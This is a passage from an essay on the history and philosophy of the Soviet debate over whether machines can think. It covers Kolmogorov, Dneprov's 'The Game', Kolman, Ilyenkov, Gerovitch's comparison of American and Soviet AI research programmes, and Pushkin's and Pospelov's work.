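Kolmogorov objected to settling the question by definition. Some people said that a machine is only an artificial creation of man and so cannot, for instance, reproduce itself. He thought it hardly intelligent to avoid an interesting question by restricting the meaning of a word. He was right, since a self-reproducing device would still reproduce if we refused to call it a "machine". An opponent could reply that Kolmogorov also won his case by definition, though his definition at least tells us what to look for.

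The other objection came from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions, together with rules for deriving statements from them that are exact enough for a machine to apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can express enough arithmetic, it contains statements that its rules can neither prove nor refute. He did this by writing, in the language of arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "the rules of this system cannot prove this sentence". If the rules never lead to falsehoods, they cannot prove the sentence, so it is true. A person reasoning outside the system can see this, but a machine that only applies the rules can never derive the sentence. Some people concluded that machines can work through a formal system, but only humans can find the answers it misses.

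Kolmogorov replied that this argument compares a real machine with an imaginary person who can answer any question correctly and carry out calculations of unlimited length. By that standard, he said, one could easily prove that human beings do not think either. He joked that to meet it, humanity would have to settle the stars, organise its calculations across infinite space and leave them to its descendants to continue. Tondl agreed on this point and added that neither machines nor people can solve a problem for which no general method exists, though both can still try approximations and trial and error.

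This defeats the argument as Kolmogorov stated it, but the British philosopher J. R. Lucas published a more careful version in the same year. Lucas needed only the claim that, for any consistent machine, he can find a true sentence that it cannot prove, so his version does not require people to be able to answer everything.

I think Kolmogorov's point about finite human beings applies here too. Gödel's sentence is true only if the machine's rules are consistent, so Lucas would have to know that they are. Nobody could check this for a system as complicated as a brain. A person can establish only that if the rules are consistent, the sentence is true, and the machine can generally prove that as well. So Gödel's theorem does not rule out a thinking machine, though it does not make one more likely either, and Kolmogorov did not suggest that it did.

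### Dneprov's stadium

Anatoly Dneprov's short story "The Game" appeared in the magazine *Znanie – sila* (1961, no. 5), within weeks of the lecture and months before Rychkova's account. It is probably not a direct reply, then, but it contains the most memorable argument against the view that machines can think. Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mickevich, a physicist who had served in military intelligence and once headed a department at *Tekhnika – molodezhi*.

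In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in rows in Moscow's Lenin Stadium. Each of them receives binary numbers from a neighbour, performs a small operation and passes the result on according to fixed rules. After three hours the narrator has handled about seventy numbers and is bored. The next day Zarubin reveals that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. They had acted as the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural, with the Georgian delegation as its memory. One word came out garbled because the student next to the narrator had walked out. Zarubin concludes that machines do not think, because nobody in the stadium understood what they were doing.

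Kirtchik points out that this closely resembles the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Dneprov also anticipated the best-known reply to Searle. A delegate called Golovin objects that nobody ever credited a single neuron with thoughts, because many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin asks whether that means the air was full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the participants, and Golovin sits down.

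He should have kept arguing, because Zarubin answers him with ridicule, and Zarubin's reasoning would also show that brains do not think, since no nerve cell understands Portuguese. Zarubin cites Turing's remark that one would have to be the machine to be certain that it thinks, but each student was only one part of the machine. Kolmogorov could have added that the stadium fails his test anyway, because translating one sentence with a dictionary and grammar is much simpler than discussing science. The story does show that his definition has a strange consequence. If a stadium could run a program good enough to hold such a discussion, however slowly, he would have to say that the whole arrangement was thinking. Many people find that incredible, but their disbelief does not show that it is false.

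### How free was the debate?

In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists came to Moscow for a conference on the philosophical problems of cybernetics, with a Party committee among the sponsors. The CIA described it in *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, a report based mainly on Soviet publications available by 1 May 1964. Most participants agreed that machines could reproduce human intellectual operations, but they disagreed about whether machines could surpass people. The physiologist Pyotr Anokhin held that a machine solves only the problems people set it, by methods people give it. Viktor Glushkov, who led cybernetics in Ukraine, replied that some machines already set themselves smaller problems on the way to solving a large one. He thought a machine could be smarter than a person or a group, but not than human society as a whole.

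The sharpest dispute was over consciousness. One group reasoned that we attribute consciousness to other people because they behave as we do, so we should also attribute it to a machine that gave the same responses. Their opponents held that consciousness has a subjective side that grew out of labour and social life.

The CIA's analysts concluded that dialectical materialism was not inhibiting this research, and they called the debate a rare example of intellectual freedom in the Soviet Union. The published record supports them. A 1963 collection opened with Kolmogorov's theses and closed with an article by Berg, who held the opposite view. But the analysts could not tell from publications what editors had rejected, and Kolmogorov's letter shows that even he had to reckon with a veto. The CIA also thought that Kolmogorov's view was gaining ground, but Kirtchik, with hindsight, finds that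 the idea of the computer as a tool eventually won among both cyberneticians and philosophers.

### Kolman: a model is not the thing

Kolman, who had defended cybernetics in 1955, now wanted to restrain its enthusiasts. His reply in the collection by Berg and colleagues was headed "Machine cannot live, and mold cannot think!" He began by conceding that Engels's definition of life had become too narrow, and that only narrow-minded enemies of cybernetics would define "machine" so as to exclude self-reproduction. But he warned that if definitions could be stretched at will, dogs and chairs would be the same because both have four legs.

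Kolman's main objection was historical. Evolution produced human beings, he argued, and human beings produced machines in the course of their social labour. A machine that writes its own program does so only because someone programmed it to. He even quoted Kolmogorov's encyclopedia article on cybernetics, according to which machines perform only auxiliary operations for purposes that people set.

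Kolmogorov had evidently changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, and the lecture contains an answer. He asked who sets the purpose of heredity, which preserves a species and also lets it vary and improve. Only the living system itself does. He wanted cybernetics to explain how ordinary causes can produce systems that pursue aims. If evolution could produce such systems without a designer, having a designer does not obviously prevent a machine from being one.

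Kolman's definition of life also raises a problem for his position. He wanted to define life by functions such as growth, self-reproduction and the regulated exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. He then predicted that engineers would build devices that model these functions, but denied that the devices would be alive. This is consistent only if modelling a function differs from performing it. Modelling growth plainly differs from growing, since calculating growth does not make anything grow. The difference is much less clear for thinking, because a machine that works out a proof has produced a proof. The CIA quotes Kolmogorov as holding that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being is a thinking being.

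Kolman had a stronger argument about alien minds. If a being is wholly unlike us, he argued, we have no more reason to credit it with thoughts and emotions than to say that opposite electric charges love each other. Kolmogorov would have to reply that such a being is like us in at least one way, because we can talk with it. Passing Kolmogorov's test is therefore a reasonable sign that a system thinks, but failing it is a poor reason to deny that it does, and he never claimed that the test covered every case.

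The engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky raised a different objection. Tondl reports that they expected automata to solve more and more intellectual problems, but in ways less and less like ours. Tondl compared this with aircraft, which resembled birds less as they improved. Kolmogorov could accept all of this, because a functional definition does not require a machine to think the way people do.

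### Ilyenkov: thought as social activity

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) was an unorthodox Marxist who, according to Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*, drew on Spinoza and Hegel and challenged the official version of dialectical materialism. Kirtchik describes his two attacks on machine intelligence and names Kolmogorov as a particular target. In a 1966 essay with two co-authors, Ilyenkov argued that Western cyberneticians had misunderstood the problem of man and machine. He saw it as a problem about relations between people, mediated by machines and the rest of material civilisation. He held that intelligence does not belong to an individual brain, because generations of people created it by working and living together. In a 1968 parody, "The Mystery of the Black Box", he added that human thought develops through contradiction, whereas a computer's binary logic excludes it.

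The argument from contradiction is the weaker of the two. A computer's circuits have two states, but this does not limit what they can represent. The computer can store two conflicting theories, compare them and revise both, just as a book can set out a paradox in ordinary letters. Kolmogorov's point about new properties in large systems applies directly, and Kirtchik quotes him as saying it is wrong to "hide behind the fact that there is no dialectic in the machine".

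The social argument is more serious. Kolmogorov could reply that Ilyenkov had explained where human thought came from but not what it must always be, the same answer Borshchev and his co-authors had given Andryushchenko. He could also point out that his own test is social, because to discuss science or literature intelligently, a system must take part in something that generations of people have made and respond to someone else's reasons.

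But with this answer Kolmogorov conceded much of what Ilyenkov wanted. A machine could pass the test only by acquiring a culture, and he did not explain how it would do so. Ilyenkov could still insist that joining a culture means sharing other people's needs and work, not only being able to talk about them.

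## Gerovitch's comparison of American and Soviet ideas of thought, 1991–2011

Kolmogorov and Ilyenkov argued about thinking machines before the Soviet Union had an official programme for building one. Gerovitch, who had a degree in applied mathematics according to his *curriculum vitae*, took up the question a generation later, after 35 years of attempts to build such machines. His Moscow dissertation, *The Dynamics of Research Programs in the Artificial Intelligence Field* (1991), is a history of those attempts. It deals mainly with the United States, where the field began and the leading researchers still worked, and only occasionally discusses Soviet work.

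### Five models of thought

Gerovitch started from researchers' disagreement about what they were doing. In a 1978 survey, 45 per cent said they worked on theoretical problems, 25 per cent that they designed intelligent systems, and 25 per cent that they did both. He thought they could all be right. A chess program is a theory of how people play if judged by how closely it resembles them, and a piece of engineering if judged by its results.

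He therefore sorted the field by the ideas of thought behind it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that its supporters protect from criticism. In Gerovitch's version, the core is a model of thinking that researchers borrow from a neighbouring science. They write one computer program after another to carry out the model, and when a program fails they replace it and keep the model. He found five research programmes of this kind in artificial intelligence (AI):

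| Research programme | What thinking is | Where the model came from |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Logical inference from axioms | Logic |
| Heuristic | Heuristic search, like finding a way through a labyrinth | Psychology |
| Connectionist | The joint activity of a network of simple units | Neurophysiology |
| Evolutionary | Random mutation and selection | Biology |
| Cognitive | Gaining and using knowledge of the world | Theory of knowledge |

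The first four programmes began in the 1950s and hardly competed, because each had its own problems to work on. In the 1960s they ran into trouble when researchers applied methods that had worked on laboratory puzzles to ordinary human situations, such as recognising objects or understanding a sentence. The cognitive programme grew out of this trouble. In the 1970s the US Defense Department's research agency held a contest for systems that understand speech. Gerovitch judged that the heuristic programme did better there as engineering and the cognitive programme as science. He thought that most of the scientific progress in the 1980s came from the connectionists, while the others were selling products. This was a good judgement for 1991, since today's language models are neural networks.

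### What the question did to the people who asked it

Gerovitch opened his discussion of "Can a machine think?" with a joke told among AI researchers. Someone asks whether a machine can think and is told that it can, but that it doesn't think because it doesn't want to, and it doesn't want to because it isn't able to want. This is roughly Andryushchenko's point about machines and needs. Gerovitch was more interested in how the question had affected researchers than in settling it, and he distinguished its moral, practical and epistemological meanings.

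The moral meaning concerns human pride. Freud had said that science wounded it three times: Copernicus moved humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin made humanity a kind of animal, and psychoanalysis denied people control of their own minds. A thinking machine would be a fourth wound. Herbert Simon, a founder of American AI, compared his position to Darwin's and Galileo's. His colleague Nils Nilsson thought it kinder to see people as machines, because we repair a faulty television rather than send it to prison. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, came to believe that AI was possible but immoral. Such talk may have cost researchers money. The Defense Department stopped paying for several robot projects begun in the late 1960s, and many people blamed the public discussion of dangerous robots.

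Philosophers and psychologists objected when researchers used words like "understanding" and "knowledge", so most researchers switched to neutral terms such as "information", "data structure" and "rule". Soviet engineers had done much the same under far greater pressure in the early 1950s, when they wrote "storage" instead of "memory".

The argument over whether machines can think also changed the problems American researchers chose. They began with chess and theorem-proving. When critics called these too simple, they took up vision and language, and when critics called those too vague, they turned to expert judgement in a narrow profession. Herbert Gelernter gave up a well-known program that proved theorems in geometry because he thought it did not reflect the basic mechanisms of the brain. Researchers also drew their tests of success from this argument. Some tried Turing's imitation game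 on their programs. John McCarthy replaced "thinking" with "common sense", by which he meant automatically drawing consequences from what one already knows, and judged his own program by that standard.

We have only one clear example of a thinking thing. The literary scholar Yuri Lotman pointed out that we can therefore hardly tell which features of human thought belong to reason in general and which are accidents of its human form. Another Soviet writer, A. V. Shileiko, showed how easily a definition of intelligence can be too broad or too narrow. A definition that requires only one intelligent action includes an ordinary lift, while one that requires the ability to do everything from playing chess to discussing Italian cinema probably excludes every human being.

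Gerovitch proposed that philosophers supply a general definition of thinking that is not modelled on human beings, and that researchers test whether their systems meet it. He complained that philosophers had so far usually set conditions no machine could satisfy, and that researchers had adjusted the conditions to suit the machines they already had. If a system one day met a proper definition, the answer to whether machines can think would be yes, but Gerovitch wrote that "we will never hear a final 'no'".

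This is right about experiments. One success would justify a yes, while no number of failures would prove that the next machine will fail. But Gerovitch also has to rule out a no based on theory. He says that anyone who denies in advance that a non-human can think has made being human part of the definition of thinking. That is a fair answer to some critics, but not to Andryushchenko, who held that thinking requires a metabolism. Bacteria have a metabolism too, so his condition excludes computers without requiring a thinker to be human.

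### Choice and creativity

In the dissertation, Gerovitch also remarked that intelligence tests do not carry over from one culture to another, because the tasks and styles of thinking differ. In his 2011 essay, *Artificial Intelligence with a National Face*, he applied this idea to the researchers. American and Soviet specialists both believed they were looking for universal mechanisms of thought. In his view, they generalised from the people around them, so their models reproduced each country's patterns of organisation and decision-making. Kirtchik summarises the contrast as between an American idea of freedom as choice and a Russian culture that valued creativity and had a certain "contempt for freedom of choice".

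Gerovitch makes the same argument in *Cybernetics Across Cultures*, using examples from daily life. Americans chose between brands in a supermarket, courses at college, answers in a multiple-choice test and candidates on a ballot. Soviet students followed a fixed curriculum in which they could choose only their sport. Their examiners wanted every intermediate step and took off marks for a method that was not in the textbook. Soviet ballots had one name on them. Soviet shoppers wondered how to find a washing machine at all, rather than which one to buy, and they might have to go through a long chain of friends, relatives of friends and friends of relatives.

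Gerovitch finds the same contrast in psychology. The American psychologist Jerome Bruner described each step in forming a concept as a choice between alternatives. The Soviet psychologist Andrei Brushlinsky, in a 1979 article on why AI was impossible, held that real thinking anticipates a solution that nobody has found yet, which makes choosing among alternatives "unnecessary".

Some of Gerovitch's examples from daily life fit his comparison poorly. A student who loses marks for departing from the textbook's method is learning to follow an algorithm, which is poor training in creativity. Of the Soviet examples, only the hunt for the washing machine fits. Gerovitch's best evidence is a remark by Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1955 that he would draw on everyone's "common experience" of choice for hypotheses about human nature. But the remark comes from an economics article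 about choice, so it does not show that everyday life led Simon to regard thinking in general as choosing.

### The Logic Theorist and the chess players

A better test is to compare a particular American model with the Soviet research that its critics set against it. Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems in elementary logic. It works backwards from the theorem:

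1. It looks for an axiom or an earlier theorem that becomes the target when one substitutes other expressions for its variables.
2. If it finds none, it looks for a known statement of the form "if P, then the target". Proving P would now be enough, so P becomes a new problem.
3. If the target has the form "if Q, then R", it can also look for a known "if Q, then S", which leaves only "if S, then R" to prove.
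4. It handles each new problem in the same way, so the problems branch like a tree. Rules of thumb, called heuristics, keep down the number of branches it has to try.

In *Rules of creative thinking* (2023), the historian Ekaterina Babintseva traces the interest in heuristics to the mathematician George Polya, whose classes Newell took at Stanford. Polya taught students to look for analogies and to work backwards from a result they assumed to be true. Simon later admitted that he and Newell never managed to turn Polya's rules into a program.

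Critics judged the Logic Theorist by different standards. The logician Hao Wang treated it as a way of proving theorems. He wrote a program without heuristics that proved 52 theorems in five minutes, and remarked that Newell, Shaw and Simon had fired cannons at sparrows without hitting one. Marvin Minsky of MIT replied that the three cared about how to solve hard problems in general. Wang's method could not reuse earlier results, and it never had to decide when to abandon an unpromising path. In his dissertation, Gerovitch uses the quarrel to show how a program can fail as engineering and still be of interest as a theory of thought.

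Veniamin Pushkin, an engineering psychologist in Moscow, judged Newell and Simon's work as a theory of thought and found it badly supported. They had collected records of people thinking aloud while solving problems, but Pushkin did not consider this enough. He wanted researchers to do experiments on thinking before they wrote programs. He was interested in railway and airport dispatchers, who mostly have no ready-made instructions for the problems they face. He used chess as a model of their work because he thought that choosing a move and directing air traffic required the same mental processes.

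In the first half of the 1960s, Pushkin asked chess players to find a winning combination and recorded their eye movements with a camera. According to Babintseva, their eyes moved repeatedly between the pieces that mattered to the problem. Pushkin concluded that a player first picks out these pieces and then builds a mental model of how they relate. On his account, the mind starts by widening the range of possible solutions and considers many of them together, whereas the Logic Theorist narrows the range and tests one branch after another.

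The recordings support part of this conclusion, that players attend to relations between pieces. They don't show that players avoid testing moves one at a time, since someone working through a sequence of captures would also look back and forth between the same few pieces. In 1969 Simon and Michael Barenfeld wrote a program whose simulated gaze moved between pieces that attacked or defended each other. Its path resembled the eye movements that another Soviet laboratory had recorded from a strong player. The American approach could therefore accommodate such data, but Simon and Barenfeld had to add a stage of perceiving relations before the search, the stage Pushkin had said was missing.

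### Managing a seaport

Kirtchik agrees that American and Soviet researchers defined AI differently, but she thinks Gerovitch's explanation can mislead. She argues that Soviet writers contrasted "creativity" with mechanism, not with freedom of choice, and called thought creative to distinguish it from calculation. She attributes the character of Soviet AI to the influence of Marxism and to the problems the field's leaders wanted to solve, which involved controlling large systems in a badly run planned economy.

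Gerovitch's main example is Dmitry Pospelov. In a 1972 book, Pospelov and Pushkin criticised what they called the "maze model" behind Newell and Simon's later program, the General Problem Solver. In that model, a solver chooses the best of several given options at each step. Pospelov and Pushkin objected that in real life people are not given the options in advance. They proposed a machine, the giromat, that would hold a model of its surroundings in memory and build the maze for itself. The name comes from a device in a Stanisław Lem novel.

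Pospelov developed this into "situational management", a method for controlling things like a seaport, a city or an ecosystem. Such a system is often one of a kind, nobody can state its purpose as a formula to optimise, and some of its parts are people with wills of their own. He therefore wanted the machine to work with descriptions close to ordinary language. It would describe distance, for example, with values such as "very close", "neither far nor close" and "quite far", and have rules for reasoning about them. He drew on Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers and Vladimir Propp's analysis of the standard characters and plots of fairy tales.

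In 1973 the Academy of Sciences set up a scientific council on AI, the field's first official body. Its head, Germogen Pospelov, was a retired air force general who shared Dmitry's surname. He promoted the field for years while insisting that machines have no intellect of their own. In 1985 he wrote that a chess tournament between computers is really a tournament between programmers. He counted about 250 Soviet AI specialists in 1986, when the United States probably had several thousand.

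The new council was selective about what it called AI. Its members classified Kaissa, the Soviet program that became world computer chess champion, as operations research because it did not imitate human players. They preferred the approach of the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, who tried for decades to program a chess master's way of thinking and never produced a competitive player. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose statistical theory of learning later became famous abroad, did not belong to the AI bodies. This weakens any explanation based on national culture, because Soviet researchers did build machines that searched through moves or learned from statistics. Soviet AI looks so uniformly devoted to human creativity partly because its organisers classified other work as something else.

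### An American visitor, and which explanation fits better

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who later pioneered expert systems, went to Moscow in the summer of 1960 for a congress on automatic control. In *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960* (1961), he judged that Soviet computer science was not far behind and that its researchers understood the fundamental principles. He thought they would advance quickly if they got priority in using computers. The programmer Andrei Yershov already knew of the American symbol-handling languages IPL and LISP and wanted to develop similar ones. But his computing centre had no equipment for typing in letters, which was the main reason its staff rarely used automatic programming.

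Feigenbaum also met Lev Gutenmakher, who was building an "information machine" with an associative memory. When Feigenbaum asked how many people worked in his laboratory, Gutenmakher answered, "Enough." Feigenbaum found Gutenmakher's ideas about memory quite close, in general terms, to those of Newell and Simon's group at RAND and Carnegie Tech. He saw only a little of Soviet research, because officials kept delegates out of most institutes not on the official tour. Still, Gutenmakher was a well-known Soviet researcher who was thinking along American lines in 1960, which is some evidence against the view that Soviet life made such ideas unnatural.

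Feigenbaum also noticed that Soviet papers leaned towards theory, while Western ones mixed theory with applications. Fifteen years later, at an international AI conference in Tbilisi, a Soviet participant complained that the American papers were effective but "without theoretical justification". The shortage of computers probably explains some of this difference, since researchers could criticise the maze model or describe a giromat without machine time.

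Kirtchik is mostly right about the meaning of "creativity", but Brushlinsky is a difficulty for her because he did contrast thinking with choosing. However, he rejected choice from an existing list, which is close to what Soviet writers meant by a mechanical procedure and has little to do with elections or supermarkets. The Soviet state also had its own reasons for praising creativity. Babintseva shows that after the 1966 party congress, educators wanted schools to teach creative problem-solving because automated industry would need it, and that American psychologists of the period defined creative thinking similarly.

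Gerovitch's dissertation contains further evidence against his later thesis. Of the five American research programmes he described there, only the heuristic one treats thinking as a choice of path. When American researchers moved from puzzles to ordinary situations in the 1960s, they too began to give machines knowledge of the world, much as Pospelov did, though they had never experienced Soviet queues for goods such as washing machines. The kind of problem researchers worked on seems to have influenced their approach more than the country they worked in.

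Kirtchik's explanation is also incomplete, because an interest in management cannot by itself account for two different views of decision-making. Simon, who had studied management before he studied computers, saw the administrator as someone who chooses among options. Pushkin and Pospelov studied dispatchers and concluded that a decision-maker must first work out what the situation is. The difference may lie in the jobs they looked at, since a dispatcher with trains converging on a junction has no list of options to start from. Or, as Gerovitch believes, it may lie in what each man's country had taught him to expect of a decision. To support Gerovitch's view, one would want examples of Soviet researchers who drew on their daily lives as openly as Simon did.
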